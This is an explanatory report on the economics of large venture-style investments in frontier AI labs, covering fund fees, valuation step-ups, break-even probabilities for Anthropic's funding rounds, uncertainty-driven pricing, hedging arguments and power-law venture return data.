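# Venture-style portfolio bets on frontier AI labs: whether aggregate returns can justify them

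## The bet and the argument for it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have raised the most from outside investors. Elon Musk's lab xAI also raised money on its own until it merged into his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into these companies, though nobody knows which of them will earn lasting profits.

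The usual defence of these bets comes from venture capital, the business of buying shares in young private companies, many of which fail. On this view, an investor need not know which company will succeed, because one very large success can pay for the failures. Investors developed this reasoning while making small investments in many companies. There are only a few frontier labs, and the investments in them are the largest that private companies have ever received.

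### Why the labs need money before they earn it

A lab has to pay for chips, electricity and scarce researchers before it has a model to sell. It then needs more chips to serve customers. Because rivals release better models within months, it soon has to train its next model too, usually at greater cost.

OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and investors covered the difference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's accounts, which reached the public through the press. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

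According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. So past losses don't explain most of the fundraising. Anthropic probably raised most of the money for future bills, since it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash.

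### How a venture fund works

Most venture money passes through funds. Pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families promise a sum to a fund and become its limited partners. The managers, or general partners, call in the money over the first few years, buy shares in companies, and wait for an exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. Then they pay out the proceeds. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, a report from the data firm PitchBook (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), puts the typical horizon of a fund at ten years.

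Managers commonly charge about 2 percent of the promised money each year and keep about 20 percent of the profits, though terms vary and many funds lower the yearly fee later. Suppose limited partners promise $100 million and pay the full fee for ten years. The fees total $20 million, which leaves $80 million to invest in companies. If those holdings triple to $240 million, the profit over the original $100 million is $140 million. The managers keep $28 million of that, and the limited partners receive $212 million, roughly double what they put in.

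The larger a fund is, the larger a win must be to matter. Stanford and colleagues give the example of a $10 million investment that returns fifty times its cost. The resulting $500 million would transform a small fund, but it equals only about 3 percent of what the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised in new funds by June 2026. A firm that large has to invest large sums in companies that can become enormous, and few companies can absorb as much money as an AI lab.

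### Rounds, valuations and gains on paper

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those just sold. The pre-money valuation excludes the new shares.

In the second quarter of 2026, for example, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money and put in $65 billion, according to *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). The post-money valuation was therefore $965 billion, and the investors in the round together got about 6.7 percent of the company. The pre-money valuation had been $350 billion three months earlier, an increase the report calls a step-up of 157 percent.

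An investor who bought in the earlier round gained about 137 percent, not 157 percent, and somewhat less if Anthropic issued other shares in between. That round raised $30 billion, so its buyers paid a price that valued the whole company at $380 billion. Going from $380 billion to $900 billion is a multiple of about 2.4 (value held divided by money invested). Stanford and colleagues also caution that investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier, and that a post-money valuation reflects the highest price in a round, which not every buyer pays.

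A multiple also leaves out time. The yearly rate of return is the multiple raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. Tripling money in five years is a return of 24.6 percent a year, while tripling it in ten is 11.6 percent. The same formula can be used to find the multiple needed to meet an investor's required return, which is the yearly return they demand for the risk and the wait. An investor who requires 20 percent a year needs about 2.5x after five years and about 6.2x after ten.

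The 2.4x on Anthropic was, at that point, a paper gain, meaning that the holding's estimated value had risen but the owner had not sold it. Buyers of 6.7 percent of the company set a price, and the valuation applies that price to the other 93 percent. Shareholders can sometimes sell privately, but they cannot count on doing so at the latest valuation. When Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) noted that "there has been no public market" for them.

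The gap between paper valuations and cash returns affects the whole venture industry. Even after SpaceX's record listing in June 2026, Stanford and colleagues estimated that US venture-backed companies that were still private were worth more than all the exits since 2016 combined.

### The scale in 2026

Investors put $300 billion into venture deals in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the quarter before, and $188 billion of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. These figures come from *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, a commentary by the venture investors Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026). They put the four companies' share at 60 percent, but $188 billion is 63 percent of the total. Waymo is Alphabet's driverless-car company, not a frontier lab. Subtracting its $16 billion leaves about $172 billion for the three labs, or 57 percent of the total.

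KPMG (2026) reported a different total for the same quarter, $330.9 billion worldwide, probably because data firms define venture deals differently. Funding is concentrated under any of these definitions. Lazarus (2026) reports in *February was the biggest month in venture history* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo raised 83 percent of the $189 billion invested worldwide in February alone.

PitchBook counted $412.7 billion of venture investment in the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with $319.2 billion in all of 2025. AI companies received 86 percent of the first-half total. Sources disagree on how much went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* cites PitchBook and puts their combined share at over 60 percent. But the rounds that PitchBook itself lists, $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion and $65 billion for Anthropic,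 add up to $217 billion, or 53 percent, which looks like the safer figure.

Worldwide funding fell to $159 billion in the third quarter, 25 percent less than in the second, and 64 percent of it went to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but the largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data company Databricks and the young lab Safe Superintelligence. US funding through September totaled $515.8 billion, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026).

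Venture funds cannot have supplied all of this from new money. US venture firms raised $72.4 billion for their funds in the first half of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *PitchBook*, 2026), a third of the $217 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic took in over the same months. Funds also spend money raised in earlier years, but a good part of the $217 billion must have come from corporations, sovereign wealth funds and other large investors. This report calls the bets "venture-style" because many of the people making them don't run a venture fund, though they often justify them as a venture fund would.

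Some funds have moved away from the old model. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in PitchBook's *Venture Monitor*, describes a split between managers who spread money over many early-stage companies and managers who hold large positions in a few frontier labs. She likens the second approach to private infrastructure finance, which also involves very large cheques and long waits.

### The argument in five premises

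Investors rarely write the argument out in full. Axios sums up the pitch to limited partners as "access" rather than "picking": the hard part is getting into the rounds at all. Tom Biegala of the firm Bison Ventures gave a more sceptical version to Garfinkle (2025), in *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight*. Investors in new model companies, Biegala said, are paying an "option value" for the chance that one of them becomes the next OpenAI or Anthropic, and some of them will certainly lose money. Made explicit, the reasoning runs like this:

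1. At the price paid, the expected multiple beats the required return.
2. A few very large wins can pay for many losses.
3. The investor holds enough sufficiently separate bets to catch a win.
4. The investor's contract passes on enough of that win.
5. The investor can hold until it arrives.

Therefore the portfolio is justified, even if nobody can predict how any single bet will turn out.

The expected multiple in premise 1 is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Premise 2 does not establish premise 1, though people who defend these investments often argue as if it did. If an investor makes ten bets of $10 million each, and nine go to zero while the tenth returns 30x, $100 million becomes $300 million. If every company had cost four times as much at the outset, the same $10 million would have bought a quarter as many shares, the winner would have returned 7.5x, and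 the portfolio would have ended at $75 million. The investor would have lost a quarter of the money even though one company far outperformed the rest, as venture investors expect. Stanford and colleagues raise this concern about the 2026 market, warning that even if AI succeeds, the returns will go to a small number of winners and many investors who paid high prices across a wide field will be exposed to losses.

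Premise 3 concerns both the number of bets and how independent they are. If each bet has a one-in-ten chance of a big win and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of no big wins is about 35 percent with ten bets and about 4 percent with thirty. But there aren't thirty frontier labs, and owning more of them helps little if one event, such as a collapse in the price of AI services, would ruin them all. An investor who cared only about the average return wouldn't need this premise, since even a single bet can be worth making if its expected return is high enough. Most limited partners, however, want some assurance that they will actually receive the average return.

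The last two premises are about whether a win reaches the investor. Even if a lab prospers, an early shareholder may get only a modest part of the gain, because new shares have diluted the holding or because other investors are paid first. The win may also come too late, such as in year fourteen for a fund built to last ten. The last boom showed the risk of putting off a listing. In 2021, as Stanford and colleagues recount, many highly valued companies could have listed but raised more private money instead, probably at better prices than a listing would have fetched. They were then stuck in the private market, and those that could not raise again lost much of their value.

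### Two meanings of "justified"

The word "justified" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It can mean that the investment was a good decision given what the investor knew at the time, or that it turned out well. People easily confuse the two, especially after a large gain.

A coin toss shows the difference between a good decision and a good result. Suppose a game costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The average payout is $1.50, so playing is a good decision for anyone who can spare the dollar, even if the coin lands tails and the dollar is lost. If heads paid only $1.50, the average payout would be 75 cents, and playing for profit would be a bad decision, even if the coin landed heads and the player made a 50 percent gain.

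One toss therefore reveals very little about whether a game was worth playing, but a hundred separate tosses reveal a great deal. Over a hundred $1 tosses, the chance of ending behind in the generous game is less than one in a thousand, and so is the chance of ending ahead in the stingy one. If a single toss settles all hundred stakes, the odds are even again and the result is mostly luck. Investors in frontier labs have only a handful of past bets to judge by, perhaps effectively fewer if the labs rise and fall together. A 2.4x paper gain on Anthropic in three months is some evidence that the earlier price was low, but it falls well short of proof that the buyers had judged the odds correctly.

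The five premises are about the decision to invest, so they can all be true of a portfolio that later loses money. A portfolio can also make a lot of money even though the buyers overpaid on any sensible estimate of the odds. The comparison with a coin makes the investor's task look easier than it is in one respect, because nobody knows the odds that a given lab will still be earning large profits in ten years, as they do with a fair coin. Anyone who agrees to a price for the lab's shares is still estimating those odds, at least implicitly.

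## How investors price a company with an unknown future

Venture investors use the venture capital method to turn guesses about a company's distant future into a price today, starting from the day they hope to sell. Anyone can also run the method backwards, using the price an investor paid to calculate the chance of success at which the purchase would earn exactly the required return. If the real chance is higher, premise 1 holds for that purchase.

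### From the exit back to the price

The investor first estimates the exit value, what the whole company will be worth when the shares can be sold. Investors usually forecast the company's revenue or profit for that year and multiply it by the ratio of value to revenue or profit at similar listed companies.

Since that money is years away, the investor discounts it, dividing by (1 + r)^T, where r is the required return and T is the number of years. At 25 percent a year for five years, the divisor is 3.05. The investor then adjusts for dilution. The lab will sell new shares before the exit, so an investor who buys none of them will own a smaller percentage of the company, perhaps 65 percent of the original stake. Finally, the investor multiplies by the chance that the exit happens, counting every other outcome as worth nothing.

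Setting the result equal to the price and solving for the chance gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = entry valuation × (1 + r)^T ÷ (exit value × share of the stake kept after dilution)

The size of the investment doesn't appear, because doubling it doubles both the cost and the payoff.

Suppose an investor in Anthropic's March 2025 round, at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, expected an exit at $1.5 trillion after five years. The numerator is 61.5 × 3.05, or about 188, and the denominator is 1,500 × 0.65, or 975, so the break-even probability is about 19 percent. An investor who put the chance of that exit at 10 percent should have accepted a valuation of no more than $32 billion.

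The 2026 round was priced at $965 billion. With the same required return, holding period and dilution, the exit value would have to be about $4.5 trillion if success were certain, and about $9.1 trillion with a 50 percent chance of success. At an exit value of $1.5 trillion, the break-even probability is 302 percent, so the purchase could not be justified on those terms even if success were certain.

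The entry valuation is the only input an investor can look up. The others are assumptions, and the exit value is probably the least certain. In October 2026, an early backer of Anthropic predicted that its shares would trade at a valuation of $2.3 to $2.4 trillion after the listing, and said this would reflect the company's underlying worth (Tully, 2026, *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX*). Five weeks later, Anthropic finished its first week of trading at $1.6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The Nasdaq fell 10 percent that week, which probably lowered the valuation. Still, a well-informed investor looking only a few weeks ahead had overestimated it by nearly 50 percent.

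The first example also relies on hindsight. It assumes an exit value of about $1.5 trillion, which was Anthropic's value at the listing price of $83 a share, but nobody knew that number in March 2025. A buyer who expected an exit at $500 billion would have needed a 58 percent chance of success, three times as high as in the example. Buyers at the time took the possibility of failure seriously. According to Dina, the venture firm Bessemer warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets.

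Treating every other outcome as worthless is pessimistic, but if failure in the first example left the lab worth $61.5 billion instead of zero, the break-even probability would fall only from 19 to 16 percent.

The revenue Anthropic would need for a $4.5 trillion exit depends on how much investors would then pay per dollar of revenue. *Crazy, and Rational*, a Venture Unlocked newsletter essay by a veteran of Silicon Valley Bank, puts Anthropic's reported revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion around the time of the round. The $965 billion valuation was about 20 times that. If the market still paid that ratio five years later, Anthropic would need revenue of about $220 billion, which means growing 36 percent a year. If the ratio had fallen to ten, it would need about $450 billion, or growth of 57 percent a year. The second case seems more natural to plan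 for, since investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue once growth slows.

Investors could also use a base rate. Venture Unlocked cites a figure from the investment firm Coatue that companies reaching $100 billion have a 31 percent chance of reaching $1 trillion. If that is right, buying at $100 billion would return 3.1x on average before dilution, even if the other 69 percent of companies became worthless. That is about 25 percent a year if the growth takes five years but only 12 percent if it takes ten, and the figure does not specify a period. It also does not apply to a company that is already near $1 trillion when the investor buys.

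Almost any price is easier to defend if the buyer plans to sell soon. A buyer at $965 billion who expected to sell in six months needed a valuation of only about $1.08 trillion, ignoring dilution, to earn 25 percent a year. But whoever bought those shares would have to make the same calculation from a higher valuation. Over six months, a buyer is mostly estimating what other investors will pay, and the lab's eventual profits matter only as far as they affect those investors' opinions.

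### What venture investors say they do

Finance courses teach discounted cash flow, in which the analyst forecasts the cash a company will produce each year, discounts each year's amount and adds them up. Subtracting the price gives the net present value. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms and found that only 22 percent used net present value to judge a deal. In an earlier survey, 75 percent of corporate finance chiefs said they always or almost always used such methods.

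The investors most often used the multiple (63 percent), followed by the yearly rate of return (42 percent). Nine percent used no financial measure, and 44 percent said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling. One in five did not forecast a company's cash flows, which is understandable because the investors reported that only 28 percent of their companies met their projections.

Investors in later-stage companies, the closest comparison for a frontier lab, relied more on calculation. Only 1 percent of them used no financial measure, and 7 percent made no forecast. But their forecasts covered only about four years on average, and they used net present value no more than other investors did.

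The expected exit influenced the price more than any other factor, although it is the one investors can check least. Of all respondents, 86 percent called it important and 46 percent called it the most important factor; among late-stage investors, 58 percent called it the most important. The next most common factor was the price of comparable companies. This is awkward for frontier labs because the obvious comparison for Anthropic is OpenAI, and vice versa. If investors price each lab against the other, one generous round can raise both valuations without any new information about profits.

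About half of the investors also used a shortcut that involves no forecast. They divided the amount they planned to invest by the percentage of the company they wanted. An investor who wants 20 percent for $10 million has set a post-money valuation of $50 million. Only 29 percent of late-stage investors did this.

Over 90 percent of respondents thought that unicorns, private companies valued above $1 billion, were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to think so. Gompers and colleagues call it a puzzle that investors keep buying. Perhaps some expected to sell before the price corrected, or had contract terms that made their shares worth more than ordinary ones. So a high price paid by professionals is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it might seem.

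Investors required an average return of 31 percent a year. Late-stage investors asked for slightly less, 29 percent, and for a multiple of 3.2x, which fits a wait of between four and five years. These targets are hard to interpret. Gompers and colleagues suggest that some early-stage investors may be quoting the return they want if the company succeeds. If a late-stage investor wants 3.2x from a success and half the companies fail completely, the average multiple is 1.6x, or about 11 percent a year over the same period. An investor who puts a 29 percent return into the break-even formula and also weights by the chance of success may be counting the risk of failure twice.

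The survey is a limited guide to the AI rounds because it predates them and covers venture firms. Much of the money for labs has come from corporations and sovereign wealth funds, which may use other methods.

### Paying in stages

The formula treats an investment as one payment followed by a wait. Venture investors usually pay for one stage of a company's work, look at the result, and then decide whether to pay for the next, so part of what they buy is the option to stop. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes this process as a series of experiments.

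The option to stop funding a project after an early test can turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of paying $800 million. Its average payoff is $80 million, so an investor who must commit all the money at the start should decline. But suppose the first $10 million pays for a test. One time in five the test goes well, and the project then has an even chance of success; otherwise it has none. The investor always spends $10 million but spends the remaining $90 million only one time in five, so the average cost is $28 million. The average payoff is still $80 million, so the average result goes from a loss of $20 million to a gain of $52 million with no change in the technology.

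This works only if the test is cheap relative to the whole project, if it reveals a lot, and if investors stop after a bad result. Early investments in AI labs may well have met the first two conditions. For a few hundred million dollars, investors could find out whether a team could build a competitive model. By 2026 a single round cost tens of billions, and the main open question was whether a lab could keep its profits once rivals had similar models, which another training run would not settle. Long commitments to buy computing power, such as Anthropic's roughly $800 billion, also make it harder for a lab to stop halfway.

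Investors have more flexibility than the lab because they don't have to join the next round. But if many stay out at once, the lab may run out of money, and the stakes they already hold could lose most of their value. The option to invest again usually has no fixed price either. Gompers and colleagues found that investors were least willing to give up pro rata rights. These rights secure a place in the next round, but generally at whatever price the new investors agree to. Most of the reward for a good test result therefore comes from shares bought before the test.

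How much investors can learn before they pay also matters. Venture Unlocked describes the giant early rounds for new labs as the premium on an option with a high strike price. The investor pays now for a claim that will be valuable only if the company becomes enormous. Its example is Reflection AI, whose valuation went from $545 million to a reported $25 billion in about a year, before it had shipped its flagship model. Anyone who bought at the higher valuation paid about 46 times as much for the same percentage of the company, still without seeing the result of the most informative test. Venture Unlocked also reports that AI companies are raising money every five or six months, which gives investors less time to learn between payments.

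### How uncertainty itself can raise a price

A second argument for high prices, which doesn't depend on stopping early, is that a company is worth more when investors are less sure how fast it will grow, even if their average forecast stays the same. Pastor and Veronesi (2004) make this argument in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*

The simplest approach uses the Gordon growth model, a standard formula in which a share's price equals next year's dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies it to a share with a $1 dividend and a 10 percent discount rate. If growth is certain to be 5 percent, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, average growth is still 5 percent, but the share is worth either $11.11 or $100, for an average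 of $55.56. Compared with certain 5 percent growth, the bad case lowers the share's value by about $9 and the good case raises it by $80.

The same asymmetry appears in a company's size. Suppose that a company will grow at a constant rate, compounded continuously, and that the investor's beliefs about the rate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Without uncertainty, the company would multiply its size by exp(μT) over T years. With it, the expected size gains a further factor:

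exp(σ²T²/2)

Over ten years, the factor is 1.65 if σ is 10 percentage points and 7.4 if σ is 20 points. Because T is squared, uncertainty that lasts many years raises the factor far more than uncertainty that ends within a year or two.

Pastor and Veronesi used a fuller model to study the Nasdaq on 10 March 2000, when the index peaked at 5,048.62. By October 2002 it had fallen to 1,114. Because many technology companies paid no dividends, they used the ratio of market value to book value, which is roughly a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. They also allowed for competitors suddenly arriving and wiping out any unusual profits. They then calculated how uncertain investors must have been for the peak prices to make sense. They judged that level of uncertainty plausible because it implied swings in share prices close to those that occurred. They concluded that the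 high prices were not necessarily a bubble.

Much of the value that uncertainty adds comes from unlikely cases of very fast growth. This weakens the argument's appeal to AI investors, for whom not knowing how large a lab might become seems to support a high price. In the ten-year example with σ at 20 points, half of the expected size comes from cases in which growth is at least two standard deviations above the mean, which have a probability of about 2.3 percent. If mean growth is 10 percent, these cases begin at 50 percent a year for ten years. That growth would turn a $965 billion company into one worth more than $140 trillion, which exceeds the world economy's annual output.

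Much the same is true of an example from Pastor and Veronesi. A share with a discount rate of 20 percent trades at 50 times its dividend. If growth is certain, that price requires dividends to grow by 18 percent a year. If growth is uncertain and spread evenly around its mean with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, mean growth of 13.06 percent is enough. But the possible growth rates then run up to just under 20 percent, where the Gordon formula gives an infinite price. The top tenth of growth rates supplies about two thirds of the share's value, and the top hundredth supplies about a third.

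No investor has data on outcomes like these, so a small change in the assumed distribution can move the price a great deal. Schwartz and Moon ran into this problem when they tried to justify Amazon's share price through uncertain growth and, as Pastor and Veronesi mention, found the implied spread of future revenue unrealistic. Pastor and Veronesi think their own later model does better. Matching the actual swings in prices is a real test of the model but not a decisive one, because prices also swing a lot when investors are merely excitable.

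The objection reduces the effect, but the effect is still large. Suppose the $965 billion company can never be worth more than $20 trillion, so any outcome above that counts as $20 trillion. With the same mean growth of 10 percent and σ of 20 points, uncertainty over ten years multiplies the expected size by about 2.4 instead of 7.4. An investor who uses the argument should state the largest size they consider possible, because the result depends heavily on it.

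Investors who buy while uncertainty is high can lose money even without bad news. According to Advisor Perspectives, Pastor and Veronesi's work implies that the valuation ratios of AI companies will fall as their economic importance becomes clearer. If a buyer paid the full factor of 7.4 and then learned that growth would exactly match the mean forecast, the holding would lose 86 percent of its value.

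### What return to demand

Everything so far has taken the required return as given. Changing it shifts the results for both Anthropic rounds considerably, even with the five-year wait and the 65 percent retained stake left as they were:

| Required return per year | Entry at $61.5 billion: break-even probability for a $1.5 trillion exit | Entry at $965 billion: exit needed if success is certain | Entry at $965 billion: exit needed at even odds |
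|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $2.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 15% | 13% | $3.0 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| 20% | 16% | $3.7 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| 25% | 19% | $4.5 trillion | $9.1 trillion |
| 30% | 23% | $5.5 trillion | $11.0 trillion |

Finance theory separates risks specific to one company, such as a failed training run, from market risk, which is the tendency of a share to fall when most other shares are falling. An investor with many holdings can largely ignore company-specific risks because they average out. Diversification can't remove market risk, so investors demand a higher return for bearing it. The usual measure of market risk is beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to move by 2 percent when the market moves by 1 percent.

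Suppose safe bonds pay 4 percent and investors want an extra 5 points for holding the stock market as a whole. A share with a beta of 2, meaning it is twice as sensitive as the market, should then return 14 percent a year, well short of 25 percent. Private shares are hard to sell, so an investor who might need the money early will reasonably ask for a higher return. Some of the gap may also be an allowance for failure or overoptimistic forecasts. An investor who has already weighted outcomes by a realistic chance of success should leave that allowance out.

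Venture investors don't seem to reason this way. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, only 5 percent gave market risk more weight than company-specific risk, and 14 percent gave it less. The other large groups either made no adjustment for risk or treated all risk alike. The 25 percent in the worked examples is therefore closer to an industry custom than to a figure an economist would derive. A lower figure is defensible for an investor with a diversified portfolio and no need for cash.

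How much market risk AI brings is uncertain. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, used job postings and employment records to measure how much listed US companies invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. A company's beta rose by about 0.05 for each standard deviation of growth in its AI workforce. Investment in robotics or other information technology had no such effect. The rise was about twice as large on days when the market did well (0.08) as on days when it did badly (0.04), which is better for shareholders than the reverse.

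At a market risk premium of 5 percentage points, an extra 0.05 of beta adds only a quarter of a point to the required return. But Babina and colleagues studied ordinary companies hiring AI staff before the current boom. A lab whose entire value depends on AI could have a much higher beta, especially once AI spending is large enough to move the whole market. Regulation may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) finds that AI's growth opportunities are associated with lower expected returns, while uncertainty about AI regulation raises them.

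Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) argues that when one technology drives so many share prices, investors should want a higher return from the whole stock market because they find it harder to spread their risk. But the post adds that people are also exposed to AI through their jobs, which may partly offset the exposure in their portfolios.

### AI shares as insurance

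That complication leads to an argument for accepting a lower return. People insure their houses even though, on average, they pay more in premiums than they get back, because the money arrives when they need it most. If AI takes away people's incomes while making AI companies rich, AI shares would also pay out when people most need the money. *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (Axios, 2025) reports an informal version of this argument circulating on Wall Street, with several sources joking that people should invest as a hedge against losing their livelihoods.

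Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents turn the idea into a formal model. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) defines a "singularity" as a sudden leap in AI productivity. When one occurs, the economy's total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. The dividends of AI companies more than triple. Because the household is poorer, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it as before, given the risk aversion Chen assumes. The household will therefore pay a high price for shares that pay out after a singularity.

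With a 0.5 percent chance of a singularity each year, AI shares in the model trade at 15.5 times their dividends and other shares at 11.1 times. With a 1 percent chance, the ratios are 26.5 and 13.3. Because AI shares are priced higher, they return less as long as no singularity occurs, about 6 percent a year compared with nearly 10 percent for other shares. For an investor entering at the $965 billion valuation, taking those four points off a 25 percent required return would lower the exit value needed from $4.5 trillion to about $3.9 trillion. The hedging argument could therefore matter a good deal for ordinary listed shares, but it would justify few venture investments that looked bad without it.

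The argument that AI shares deserve a lower required return because they act as insurance also fits private investors poorly. In Chen's model, households bid up listed AI shares because they cannot buy private stakes, and most of the premium would disappear if they could. A singularity would make the holders of those private stakes rich, so they don't need the insurance. Sovereign wealth funds and university endowments don't need it either, because they have no salary to lose. Such investors might still gain if they can later sell to worried households at a high price. But that gain belongs in the exit value in the break-even formula, and lowering the required return as well would count it twice.

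Insurance is also worth less if it might not pay. In Chen's model, a 20 percent chance that a singularity ends in human extinction reduces the AI ratio from 26.5 to 20.5, because no investors would be alive to collect. Taxing the winners and paying everyone else would also shrink the premium. The most damaging possibility for an investor in today's labs may be that AI displaces workers while competition drives down the price of AI services. The gains could then go to customers or to companies that don't yet exist, and an investor who lost their job to AI would lose their investment too.

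AI agents wrote nearly all of Chen's paper. Chen wrote the preface and acknowledges there that one proposition, about whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The share-price results don't depend on that proposition, but they are very sensitive to how severe the singularity is assumed to be, which is a bigger worry. In a more severe singularity, where household consumption halves, the model produces no finite price for AI shares. Chen's market evidence, mainly that the Nasdaq has risen faster than the broader S&P 500, would fit many other explanations.

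Bond prices are a more independent check on what investors expect from AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. Under standard theory, yields should have risen if investors had simply expected everyone to become richer, because people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now.

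Chen's theory could explain the result. If good news for AI is bad news for many households, they'll want more safe savings. But Andrews and Farboodi list several other possible explanations. Wealthy shareholders might be saving their gains, or investors might think AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't separate these explanations, and bond yields alone can't show whether anyone is buying AI shares as insurance.

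## Why a few winners carry a venture portfolio

Premise 2, that a few very large wins can pay for many losses, is the best documented part of the argument. Several firms have recorded the returns on thousands of venture investments, and in the records that break down the gains, a small minority of investments produced most of them. But most of this evidence comes from small investments in young companies, and returns on a frontier lab valued at hundreds of billions of dollars may follow a different pattern.

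### What individual investments have returned

Venture investors often say that in a good portfolio, a third of the companies fail, a third return the money invested, and a third do well. The venture firm Correlation Ventures found worse results across more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that 65 percent returned less than investors had put in, 10 percent returned at least 5x, and only 4 percent returned at least 10x. These figures count financings, so a company that raised money four times appears four times.

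Correlation later repeated the exercise with more than 27,000 financings from 2009 to 2018. Levine (2019) reports in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* that almost two thirds of them still lost money and fewer than 4 percent reached 10x, even though the market had been much stronger. More than half of the dollars invested also lost money.

In his earlier post, Levine applies the first set of figures to an imaginary $100 million fund with equal stakes in 20 companies. The fund ends with about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10 percent a year. Almost $100 million of that comes from 0.8 of a company, or 4 percent of the 20. (The post says this group returned 5x, apparently by mistake, since 4 percent is the share that returned 10x or more.) A real fund either finds such a winner or doesn't, and Levine calculates that a fund without one would fail to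 return its investors' money after fees.

Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has records of about 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. *In praise of failure* (Evans) reports that around half returned less than they cost. About 6 percent returned more than 10 times their cost. These winners received 4.5 percent of the dollars invested and produced about 60 percent of total returns, according to *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015). Horsley Bridge chose the funds it backed, which may explain why fewer of its investments lost money than in Correlation's data.

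If "returns" here means all the money that came back, and the whole portfolio doubled, the winners must have returned about 27x on average, and the other 95.5 percent of the money about 84 cents on the dollar. Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did. They made up for it because their investments that returned more than 10x averaged almost 70x, compared with around 20x at the good funds.

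A third set of data comes from AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) studied 1,808 early investments as they stood in June 2019. One percent of the profitable ones had returned 22x or more, and the best had returned over 100x. Othman does not give the share of investments that lost money, and the multiples include paper gains.

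| Data | Investments | Period | Lost money | 10x or more | Part of returns from the 10x group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures, first study | Over 21,000 | 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% | Almost half, in Levine's model fund |
| Correlation Ventures, second study | Over 27,000 | 2009–2018 | Almost two thirds | Under 4% | Not given |
| Horsley Bridge | About 7,000 | 1985–2014 | About half | About 6% | About 60% |
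| AngelList | 1,808 | Status in June 2019 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

*What Happens to the Typical AngelList SPV Investment?* (Othman, 2023), a later AngelList study, partly fills the gaps in the last row. It covers special purpose vehicles (SPVs), each of which pools investors' money to buy shares in one company. The median SPV took about three years to break even and then stayed close to 1x. Even an SPV at the 75th percentile had only doubled after about four years. Othman's rule of thumb is that the bottom 90 percent of early investments together produce no gain, so any profit comes from the top 10 percent.

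### Returns that only successes reveal

A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, lists its shares or finds a buyer. All of these are more likely if it is doing well, so an average of the observed returns has a selection bias because it leaves out many companies that did poorly.

Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, tried to correct for selection bias using 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. About 21 percent of the rounds ended in a listing, 20 percent in an acquisition and 9 percent in closure. Nearly half were in companies that were still private. Some sale prices were also missing, so Cochrane could calculate a return to exit for only about 22 percent of the rounds.

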